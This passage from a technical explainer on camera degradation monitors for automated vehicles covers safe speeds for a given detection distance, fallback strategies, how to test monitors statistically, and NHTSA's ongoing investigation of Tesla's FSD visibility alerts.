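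All these figures assume that the driver gets a request to take over. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews experiments in which the automation failed without issuing one. In one of them, drivers braked later and took over less well than when driving manually. In another, when the lane-keeping failed, drivers occupied with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

### A safe speed for the distance the camera can see

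If the car slows down early enough, it may not need the driver at all. It must be able to stop within the distance R at which its detector reliably finds an obstacle. With a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, this means

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R, so the highest safe speed is v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With R = 60 m, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is 19.3 m/s, or about 69 km/h. The table also gives limits for other distances and for a slippery road.

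| Detection distance | Safe speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Safe speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 60 m | 69 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 100 m | 96 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 200 m | 147 km/h | 110 km/h |

The detection distance may be much shorter than the visibility. In fog with a visibility (optical range) of 60 m, a detector that needs 22% of an object's contrast can find the object only within 30 m. This lowers the safe speed from 69 to 43 km/h. A monitor that reported the visibility without testing the detector would let the car go far too fast.

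The system should also account for the uncertainty of the estimate, using a direct counterpart of the protection level. Suppose a monitor estimates the detection distance as 120 m, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 m. For a 1-in-1,000 risk of overestimating, the car should rely on only 89 m. At 100 km/h it needs 106 m to stop, so the camera is unavailable, even though the estimated 120 m would be enough. At 85 km/h the camera is available, so its availability can be expressed as a speed limit instead of a yes or no.

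### Slowing, handing over or stopping

The three fallbacks need different lengths of road and suit different kinds of degradation. The distances in the table are for a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking gently at 2 m/s².

| Fallback | Distance used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 69 km/h | 132 m | Of little use if the camera can no longer see anything |
| Hand over with 8.65 seconds' notice | 260 m | Needs an attentive driver who can see better than the camera |
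| Stop | 225 m | Leaves a stationary car for others to hit |

Slowing down helps in fog because the detector doesn't need as long a range at a lower speed. It doesn't help when mud on the camera hides the lane at every distance. Handing over control is the better response to mud, because the driver can still see clearly. A driver who takes over in fog also has a poor view, so the car should slow down whether or not it hands over. If it brakes gently from 108 to 79 km/h during a four-second handover, it travels 16 m less in that time than it would at a constant speed.

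Stopping is the last resort, and where the vehicle stops matters because a following driver at 100 km/h who can see 60 m can't avoid a car standing in the lane. The vehicle therefore has to start looking for a safe place to stop while its camera still works well enough to find one.

In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that adjusts its own limits to the conditions. Every two seconds, a vision-language model classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting from the front camera image. Fixed rules convert these labels into two numbers, one for tyre grip and one for how reliably the car can perceive the road ahead. Lower grip tightens the limits on braking and steering, and less reliable perception increases the required following distance. A conventional controller chooses actions within these limits 20 times a second.

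In the CARLA simulator, the system completed every trial of lane keeping and car following across a range of weather, road surfaces and lighting, and outperformed two other controllers. Removing either adjustment made it worse. These results support slowing as a fallback. However, the only weather labels were clear, heavy rain and dense fog, matching what the simulator offers, and the classifier sets the camera's limits using images from that same camera. If it labels a foggy image as clear, the formal safety rules will enforce the wrong limits.

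### Could a learned model do without the alarm?

The main objection to an explicit monitor is that a large enough network can learn to handle a poor camera without one. A fusion network could give the camera less weight in fog and rely on radar, and a driving model could slow down as human drivers do. Neither would need a threshold, and adjusting gradually would avoid the abrupt interruptions that false alarms cause. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) takes this approach, processing camera and lidar data separately so that one failed sensor does less damage to the rest.

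In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) provide some of the best evidence on both sides. They added a camera to two detectors that already used lidar and radar, and tested them on real recordings in weather that included fog, rain and snow. The table gives the average precision for cars in bird's-eye view.

| Detector and view | No camera | Camera added, no reliability weighting | Camera added, RAF weighting |
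|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, clear view | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| L4DR, partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| L4DR, fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, clear view | 68.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF, partly blocked | 73.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF, fully blocked | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

Without reliability weighting, both detectors performed worse with a blocked camera than with no camera. Ordinary training did not teach them to ignore the blocked camera. Reliability-Aware Fusion (RAF) estimates how reliable each part of the image is and gives less weight to the unreliable parts. This removed almost all of the harm from a blocked camera while keeping the benefit of a partly clear one.

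The way RAF learned these weights weakens the case against an explicit monitor. Training the weighting only to improve detection reduced L4DR's overall precision from 78.6 to 76.4. The weighting worked when it was trained on images labelled as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. The successful version therefore contains an explicit estimate of the camera's condition, which a vehicle could also use to raise an alarm. RAF also needs lidar and radar to fall back on, which a car with only cameras doesn't have.

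Guo and Song tested three driving models that plan directly from images. Qwen-Drive slowed down when glare or dirt affected part of the image, consistent with the objection, but it did not show this caution in fog, where its collision rate rose in the main test. AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or went faster when the degradation hid a road user.

The same researchers reduced collisions without retraining the models by filling degraded parts of the image from the last clean frame. If more than a quarter of the frame was degraded, they replaced the whole frame. This method doesn't require alerting the driver, but it requires a check that finds the degraded parts. The replacement can also be two seconds old, and in that time a car at 30 m/s moves 60 m and a pedestrian may have stepped into the road. Fog required a different repair because, when it is already in every frame, there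 is no clean frame to copy.

Other models adjust themselves while driving. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this kind of adaptation on six models in severe artificial fog. It recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. For example, if fog had raised the collision rate from 1% to 3%, adaptation would lower it to about 2.5%.

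A small average error can also make a model seem to cope better than it does. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests, heavy fog increased the average distance between Alpamayo R1's planned path and the recorded one only from 2.00 to 2.09 m. But across all the disturbances, errors grew most when the model had to stop for a signal or follow another vehicle, where a wrong plan is especially dangerous.

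A changed plan doesn't prove that a system is driving more cautiously. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) altered real driving images for six models and found that making a scene look like night changed every model's plan more than removing a pedestrian did. At the recorded speed, removing the pedestrian changed the models' collision rates by at most 0.4 percentage points. The collision rate depended mainly on how far each model planned to drive. These tests compared planned paths with recordings and didn't let the models correct their plans on the next frame, so they may overstate the danger.

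Learned weighting is useful because RAF improved detection in partly blocked images, where a simple flag would have discarded all of the camera's data. But so far it has worked best when it includes an explicit estimate of reliability, and driving models without such an estimate have slowed down inconsistently. A driving model could change this conclusion by keeping to a safe speed for its detection distance in real fog, on many roads and without a separate monitor. Even then, a car that relies on its driver as the fallback would have to tell the driver when to take over.

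## How would one show that a monitor works?

Tests measure the missed-alarm and false-alarm rates that determine whether a camera counts as available. Every test needs a rule for which alarms are correct. For a vehicle, an alarm is correct if perception has fallen below its requirement or is about to. Many published tests use an easier rule, such as whether the monitor recognises fog.

### Recognising weather and recognising failure

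In a made-up test, a car drives 1,000 sections of road, half in clear air and half in fog, and its detector falls below the requirement in 120 of the 1,000. Monitor A is a weather classifier that is right 95% of the time and raises an alarm whenever it reports fog. Monitor B tries to estimate whether the detector is failing, whatever the weather.

| Road sections | Number | Alarms from A | Alarms from B |
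|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, perception adequate | 480 | 24 | 10 |
| Clear, perception inadequate | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Fog, perception adequate | 400 | 380 | 24 |
| Fog, perception inadequate | 100 | 95 | 88 |

Monitor A catches 96 of the 120 failures but also raises false alarms on 404 of the 880 adequate sections, or 46%. Monitor B catches 104 failures, with false alarms on only 4% of the adequate sections. As a weather classifier, B would be right 59% of the time, so anyone choosing between the two by testing weather recognition would pick the wrong monitor.

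*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* shows the same problem with real image classifiers. Its experiments simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by telling it which images were unfamiliar. The detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. This was true even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which no classifier could label correctly, and the detector missed a larger share when the images were merely altered. It would also reject many correct outputs. In one example, brightening the images lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

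In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, some of the three detectors met the requirement and others did not in 2,626 of the 4,201 weather settings (63%). A monitor that judged only the weather would give the same verdict for all three, so it would be wrong about at least one of them in each of those settings.

Testers need to set the requirement before they see the results, because it determines which alarms count as false. Raising the minimum F1 in that study from 0.65 to 0.70 would put RT-DETR-L below the requirement even on the unedited images, and a monitor that raised no alarm in clear weather would then be missing a failure. The requirement can also account for danger. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should intervene only for hazardous errors.

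### Where the test data come from

No single source of test data provides known visibility, natural conditions and enough separate episodes.

| Source | True visibility | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered weather | Exact, because the software sets it | As many images as needed | Natural mixtures of spray, reflections, dirt and glare |
| Fog and rain chambers | Instruments can measure it | A few staged scenes, repeated at will | Long distances, ordinary traffic, natural daylight |
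| ACDC and DAWN | No measurement | ACDC has 4,006 labelled images | Mild or mixed weather in ACDC, clear weather in DAWN |
| Fleet recordings | Usually no measurement on the road itself | Potentially millions of kilometres | Labels, and episodes that the cars did not save |

Artificial weather can be much easier or harder for a monitor to recognise than real weather. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that flag unfamiliar images, setting each threshold to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. One of the best monitors caught every image with artificial rain, which included drops on the lens, but missed 35% of the real rain images in ACDC, where the rain was only in the surroundings. With artificial fog, the same monitor missed 36% of images at a low density and none at a higher one.

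Software that edits camera images leaves the readings from every other sensor unchanged. When Dario and colleagues added fog to their runway images, the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so their check on operating conditions could not react to the fog. A fair test of a monitor that also uses a rain sensor or radar would need matching changes in those signals.

In a chamber, testers can hold the fog at a measured density and drive past the same dummy pedestrian repeatedly. They can then find the distance at which the detector loses the dummy and check whether the alarm came before that. Zhang and colleagues list such facilities alongside datasets and simulators in their survey. The length of the building limits the test, though, because a chamber would have to be more than 95 m long to reproduce the stopping distance of a car at 110 km/h. Passing a staged scene many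 times is also little evidence of how the monitor behaves on other streets.

ACDC shows real weather, but its adverse recordings include only intense fog, rain, snow or darkness, and only one of these at a time, so there is no fog at night. It also lacks mild conditions, in which perception is close to its limit and a monitor's decision is hardest. A monitor may therefore separate ACDC's bad weather from clear weather much more easily than it could on the road.

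Another difficulty is that ACDC's camera was in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A monitor could therefore score higher in those three conditions by recognising reflections and marks on the glass, though this can't explain good results at night.

Fleet recordings come closest to the conditions in which a monitor will operate, in their natural proportions, but the rule for saving clips can skew the collection. If a car stores a clip only when the monitor raises an alarm or the driver brakes hard, the collection will lack episodes in which neither happened. Saving clips at random times as well would correct this, but it would mean storing many uneventful ones.

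*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that ordinary driving can provide a monitor's false-alarm rate, and that running two monitors on the same images can show which is better. Neither method gives an absolute detection rate for conditions outside the system's intended use, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Simple checks are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope use happens outside Germany and a check detects 99% of those cases, so it detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

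Aher concludes that a rigorous test of a camera monitor would measure visibility, lens contamination, illumination and detection performance together and continuously on the road.

### Labelling what people cannot see

Suppose a foggy image contains ten cars, but the people labelling it can see only six. If the detector finds the same six, its recall is 1.00 according to the labels but 0.60 in reality. If the required recall is 0.80, perception would pass the test, and a correct alarm from the monitor would be counted as false. Such labels are least reliable in poor visibility, where the monitor matters most, and testing against them favours monitors that rarely raise an alarm.

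ACDC reduced the problem by repeating each route in clear weather and using satellite positions to match the images. Annotators first marked only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then used the clear view and the original bad-weather video to fill gaps and correct mistakes. In one snowy image, nobody could identify an area at the lower right until the clear view showed that it was road.

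The areas that changed between the two stages form a map of where a person needed more than the image. The work took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,200 hours for all 4,006 images.

A clear view taken on another day shows the road, buildings and signs, but not the pedestrians and moving cars that were there in the fog. Later frames of the foggy video can show some of them, because a car that is invisible at 80 m may be obvious a few seconds later at 30 m. A pedestrian who turns off before the camera gets close could still be missing from the labels. Placing dummies and parked cars at measured positions avoids this, as does recording the scene with a radar that still works in fog.

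Repeat drives at the same location also help separate the effect of the weather from that of the location. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* describes CATS-V2V, a dataset of ten drives at each of ten locations in varied weather and light. All the drives are tied to a detailed map, but the traffic still differs between visits.

### How many foggy drives are enough?

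If a monitor misses a share p of degraded episodes, its chance of getting through n independent episodes without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 episodes without a miss. The table gives the number for other limits and for a test plan that allows one miss.

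| Miss rate to stay below | Episodes needed, no misses | Episodes needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a monitor that is better than required may fail the test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 episodes without a miss. Developers who want a good chance of passing need a longer test that allows some misses. They have to choose its length in advance, because continuing to test until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

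An episode is a continuous period in which perception is below its requirement, and each one should come from a different drive. Ten minutes of fog at ten frames a second provide 6,000 frames, but the fog, the camera and much of the scenery stay the same throughout. If the correlation between frames from one drive is ρ, then m frames are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 6,000 frames and a ρ of 0.5, the result is 2. Even with a ρ of 0.1, they are worth only 10.

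Spacing out the images may not make them independent. In ACDC, images selected from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 m apart, whichever comes first. A car at 50 km/h covers 50 m in 3.6 seconds, so an hour of driving in one fog bank could supply 1,000 images that meet the rule. Dario and colleagues had 2,212 test images of only 79 runways. If results for the same runway are strongly correlated, the number of runways is the better guide to the effective sample size, and zero misses across all 79 would show only that the monitor's miss rate is below 3.7%.

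The sample is even smaller for rare objects. The ACDC fog images that Mahin and colleagues used contain 238 people but only 23 buses, so one extra missed bus lowers recall for buses by more than four percentage points.

The result from the 299 episodes also applies only to their particular mix of conditions. If 20 of them are in fog and the rest are in rain or darkness, catching all 20 shows only that the miss rate in fog is below 14%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% in each of the three conditions would require 299 episodes of each.

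How long such a test takes depends on how often fog occurs. In a region with 40 foggy days a year, one car that records one suitable episode per foggy day would need about seven and a half years to collect 300. Thirty cars could do it in three months of typical weather if they were far enough apart to encounter different fog. False alarms are easier to measure because clear driving is plentiful. About 300 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours.

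### What a credible report contains

A reader who has to decide whether to rely on a monitor needs four results:

- the missed-alarm and false-alarm rates at the threshold used in the vehicle, with the number of independent episodes behind each;
- the lead time in seconds, including episodes in which the alarm came late;
- the results in weather and places that were absent from the monitor's training data;
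- the gain in safety over having no monitor, and its cost in availability.

AUROC can't replace the first item because it covers all thresholds, while a vehicle uses one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose that threshold for image classifiers and judges each monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes its comparisons at the threshold with the best F1. Finding that threshold takes labelled failures, which engineers won't have for unforeseen weather, so the resulting figures may be better than a vehicle could achieve.

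An average lead time can hide late alarms. If nine alarms come 10 seconds before perception fails and the tenth comes 2 seconds after, the mean lead time is still 8.8 seconds. Late alarms can be common. In one set of results from the robot tests in *RESCUE*, every monitor raised the alarm too late in more than half of the episodes where both the alarm time and the last time an intervention could help could be determined.

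Differences in run length can inflate a monitor's score. In the same tests, a monitor that raised an alarm when a robot had gone too long without progress had an AUROC of 0.979. After the researchers corrected for the length of each run, the AUROC fell to 0.637, because failed runs tend to last longer and give the monitor more time to raise an alarm. A road test could have the same flaw if its foggy drives were longer than its clear ones.

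To test a monitor in unfamiliar conditions, researchers have to withhold whole drives or locations. Dario and colleagues divided their images by runway because images of the same runway are too similar, and ACDC's test images come from different areas than its training images. To support a claim about unseen weather, researchers must also leave out an entire condition, such as fog at night.

Comparing a monitor with having no monitor can overstate its benefit, because rejecting images at random also catches some errors. The table shows results from Dario and colleagues for ordinary runway images without added fog, converted to counts per 1,000 images. The detector made an error in 202 of every 1,000 images. The last column shows how many of those 202 a monitor would catch on average if it rejected the same number of images at random.

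| Monitor | Images rejected | Bad images caught | Caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of aircraft position and attitude | 205 | 46 | 41 |
| Unfamiliarity monitor | 191 | 41 | 39 |
| Feature monitor | 106 | 40 | 21 |
| All three | 408 | 97 | 82 |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the bad images, but they also rejected 39% of the good ones. Random rejection would have caught almost as many bad images. Only the feature monitor clearly beat chance. The paper concludes that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

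Simulator tests can show whether a monitor makes the vehicle safer, which counting images can't do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Comparing the runs shows which dangerous behaviour the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary. The tests include the fallback, so an alarm that comes too late for the vehicle to brake doesn't count as a success.

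### Comparisons in real bad weather

As of December 2026, no benchmark appears to compare different kinds of degradation monitor in real fog, rain and darkness and score them against actual perception failures. Several studies do part of this.

Keser and colleagues compared many monitors on real ACDC images, but scored them on how well they distinguished bad weather from clear weather. They also checked one monitor against perception errors, using images from Indian roads and networks trained on European streets. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised one network's pixel-labelling score from 43.6 to 49.4, a modest gain for discarding three quarters of the images. The test also didn't isolate the effect of weather.

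Among the studies that judged monitors by a detector's performance, those by Aher and by Dario and colleagues used artificial fog. Zimmermann and colleagues used real rain, snow and fog, but did not compare the main kinds of monitor in those conditions.

An older comparison, in ACDC itself, tested whether a network that labels every pixel could also mark the areas that people had been unable to identify. The score rewards low confidence in those areas and high confidence elsewhere. The network DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0 when every pixel was treated as fully reliable, which is equivalent to having no monitor, and 67.8 when its own confidence was used. Perfect knowledge of the unidentifiable areas would have raised the score from 70.0 to 73.3 overall, and from 59.2 to 67.1 at night. However, a network does not always fail in the areas that people can't identify.

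ACDC could also support a first benchmark with the right target. Researchers would run several detectors on its images, mark the images on which each detector fell below a fixed requirement, and compare the monitors on the same images. They could measure the false-alarm rate on the clear views, provided that the monitors couldn't identify those views from the camera's position behind the windscreen. The labelled images are too far apart to time an alarm to the second, so measuring lead time would require continuous recordings with labels throughout.

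## What did the US investigation of Tesla's monitor find?

NHTSA has been examining Tesla crashes in fog, dust and sun glare since October 2024. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the degradation monitor's alarm was missing or late. It has not decided whether the cars have a safety defect, and no public figures show how often the monitor fails.

### From radar to a monitor

The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that Tesla now calls "FSD (Supervised)" because the driver has to watch the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, giving up a sensor that could have checked the cameras independently. NHTSA writes that Tesla developed the degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that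 Tesla engineers had advised against removing the radar.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility was in a fatal crash, which according to Electrek killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed the crash report that NHTSA requires on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA gives these dates but does not say that the crash prompted the update, though the timing suggests a connection. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the reason for every change to the monitor.

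NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, based on four crashes and covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and comparison with other manufacturers, and has historically been the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

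The alleged defect also changed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it was FSD's failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. In the 2026 documents, it is the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer wording, Tesla could correct the alleged defect by warning drivers earlier, even if the cameras performed no better in fog.

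### What the crashes show

NHTSA's summaries from March 2026 report what its staff found in crash data and in Tesla's answers. The defect itself is still an allegation.

One person died and one was injured in the nine crashes. NHTSA lists two as reported by the manufacturer and seven as coming from mandatory crash reports or the media. It says the monitor did not detect the conditions, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA doesn't publish how many crashes involved a missed alarm and how many a late one, or how many seconds the late alarms left. The two problems can need different repairs. A missed alarm may require more training images of dust, for example, while a late one may require a lower threshold or a shorter wait before the alarm.

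Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, NHTSA writes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", and the monitor either gave no alarm or left the driver too little time to react. NHTSA doesn't say whether its count of nine includes any of these crashes.

Tesla estimated that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, since an alert one second earlier could affect a crash without giving the driver enough time to avoid it. The estimate also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated monitor, but in March 2026 it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency planned to analyse six more recent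 incidents, which could provide better evidence about the updated monitor if any of the cars had it.

Nobody has published how often the monitor worked, so the nine crashes can't be used to calculate a missed-alarm rate. If the monitor had given a timely alarm in 1,000 other dangerous episodes, nine failures would mean a missed-alarm rate of 0.9%. If it had given one in 20, the rate would be 31%. Missed alarms that didn't lead to a crash would raise either figure. NHTSA has asked for the monthly distance driven with FSD, but not for the distance driven in fog or glare, so the mileage alone would not give a crash rate for those conditions.

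The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period, though this is not a finding that Tesla withheld crashes. NHTSA doesn't explain what the limitations were. If Tesla searched for low-visibility crashes by looking for the monitor's alarms, it would miss those in which the monitor raised no alarm.

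A change in NHTSA's definitions makes such crashes harder to overlook. The 2024 request mentioned crashes in which the car had detected reduced visibility or a consumer had alleged it. The 2026 request added crashes in which someone identified the reduced visibility afterwards.

### What NHTSA asks about the monitor

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many of them about how, and how well, the monitor works. The table lists the requests whose answers would reveal most about its performance.

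| Information requested | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct silences | Error rates on Tesla's own data |
| The threshold for an alarm, with the date of and reason for each change | Whether Tesla accepted more missed alarms to reduce false ones |
| Number of training, validation and test examples, including those with fog, glare or airborne dust | Whether the monitor learned from conditions like those in the crashes |
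| Ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor | What Tesla treats as degraded |
| Times from an obscured view to its recognition, and from its detection to an alert | How much warning the driver gets |
| Maximum detection and classification distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How far FSD can see in each condition |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Gaps that Tesla already knows about |

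NHTSA's first four requests cover two versions of the monitor, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. Both appear to be trained classifiers, since NHTSA asks about their training data and thresholds. The Ranker seems to be the newer version, judging by the names. NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had the Ranker, but doesn't describe how either version works or state whether the Ranker is the update that Tesla began in June 2024.

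A serious weakness could still go unnoticed in the four counts, because NHTSA doesn't ask for them separately for each condition. For example, a monitor that missed 2% of 900 images with fog or glare and 50% of 100 images with dust would miss 68 of the 1,000 images. The overall miss rate of 6.8% wouldn't reveal that the monitor fails on half of the dusty images. NHTSA does request the number of dust images in the test data, but that number would show only that such a weakness could go unnoticed.

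The requested times matter because the delays add up. In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a fog bank comes into view 100 m ahead. The monitor takes two seconds to recognise the fog and another second to alert the driver. By then the car has travelled 90 m and is 10 m from the fog. A meta-analysis found an average driver response time of 2.72 seconds. A driver who took that long would first steer or brake about 70 m into the fog. If FSD disengaged two seconds after the alert, nobody would be in control for the last 0.7 seconds before the driver responded. NHTSA therefore also asks for the interval between alert and disengagement, and whether the car slows down or brakes before it disengages.

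The detection distances would help show how fast the car could safely travel in each condition, and therefore whether an alarm came early enough. The request covers both detection and classification because a system may detect an object before it can identify it.

NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections, and the unnecessary braking they cause, in reduced visibility. It asks what Tesla gave up in return. For example, a hypothetical monitor's score might average 0 when the camera is adequate and 2 when it is degraded, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 2 would reduce false alarms from 16% to 2% but increase missed alarms from 16% to 50%. Drivers would notice the smoother ride immediately, but they would notice the missed alarms only in bad visibility. The request is not evidence that Tesla made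 this trade. Better training data could reduce both kinds of error, so NHTSA also asks which technique Tesla used for each change.

The investigation will probably reveal little about ordinary rain and darkness. NHTSA treats them as conditions that wipers and headlights may overcome, and doesn't include them in its list of conditions for the detection distances. But the night-time losses measured by Mahin and colleagues suggest that headlights don't necessarily make a dark road easy for a detector. A monitor could satisfy NHTSA in fog, dust and glare and still miss many failures at night.

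### The alert without a chime

A driver also has to notice the alarm. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA states this as fact, and asks why Tesla made the change and whether anyone studied its effect on drivers. NHTSA has not found that the change contributed to a crash. The change can't explain the fatal crash, which happened earlier, in November 2023.

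A driver watching the road may miss a silent on-screen message, but drivers may also come to ignore a chime that is often a false alarm. Judging whether the change made driving safer would require the false-alarm rate before the change and drivers' response times to both versions. Tesla may have these figures, but neither is public.

Some alerts may not reach the driver. For each crash, NHTSA asks how many visibility alerts were visual, visual with sound, or not shown to the driver. If a car recorded only hidden alerts, its monitor would have detected the degradation without the driver knowing. Improving the monitor's accuracy would not fix this.

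NHTSA is also examining what drivers expect from FSD. It asks Tesla whether 15 public statements match the system's intended capabilities and its performance in testing or use. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to slow down before an alert or to take a quiet alert seriously.

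NHTSA raised this concern before the investigation began. In a May 2024 email, which NHTSA attached to its first request, an official listed seven Tesla social media posts that the agency thought conflicted with the company's instructions to drivers. One promoted a video of a driver who put their hands on the wheel only to respond to a warning. The official asked Tesla to review its messages but did not order it to change them.

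### "Radar Saves Us"

One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA in response to the first request was titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA writes that the document appears relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency now wants the test records behind the document, internal messages about it and an explanation of how it relates to those changes.

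The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Fred Lambert, the site's editor, argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. He is guessing mainly from the title. The document could contain such evidence, but it could also describe a few incidents with the older cars, or a proposal that later tests contradicted. Its date and test data would help determine which is true.

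If Tesla had measured how often radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed in fog, NHTSA could compare that figure with the performance of the monitor that Tesla introduced when it moved to cameras alone. NHTSA could not make that comparison using a document that only praised radar.

### Tesla's side

Tesla's position is that FSD assists a driver who remains responsible. At a meeting in April 2024, it told NHTSA that its owner's manual, in-car display and videos instruct drivers to stay vigilant and explain that the car is not autonomous. If drivers followed those instructions, a missed alarm would be less dangerous in fog, because they would see the fog themselves. Vigilance helps less with glare, because a driver wearing sunglasses or using the sun visor may still see well when the camera cannot, and so have no reason to suspect a problem.

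Musk argues that radar adds more noise than information. According to Electrek, he told Lambert that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer. In the same exchange, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did and reports that Musk didn't respond.

According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human viewing. This could help if the processing, rather than the sensor, removes the detail. Suppose a sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and the processing turns everything above 2,000 white.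 A car at 2,300 in front of a sky at 2,600 would be invisible in the processed picture, but the two would differ by 300 levels in the raw data.

The claim, as NHTSA reports it, is about glare, not fog or dust. No public test shows how much glare the new method can handle. NHTSA has asked for test results, which cars and software versions have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds after introducing the feature. If the detector can now work in stronger glare, unchanged thresholds might cause false alarms, while thresholds relaxed too far might let the monitor miss glare that reaches the detector's new limit.

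Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked answers secret permanently, arguing that they explain how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors. It added that others could use the information to damage its brand. Competitors could learn from a description of the algorithm, but the argument about competitors seems weaker for a count of missed and false alarms.

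Later answers are equally hard to examine. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight incidents from another request. Tesla supplied the data on those eight nine days before the upgrade. The 30 entries may overlap with one another or with the nine crashes, so they can't be added to the count.

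In a separate lawsuit by The Washington Post, a federal judge allowed NHTSA to withhold Tesla's crash descriptions and its hardware and software versions, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that releasing data on the conditions in which the system is designed to operate would cause harm. Without the software versions, outsiders can't tell whether a car that crashed had the updated monitor.

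### Where the case stands

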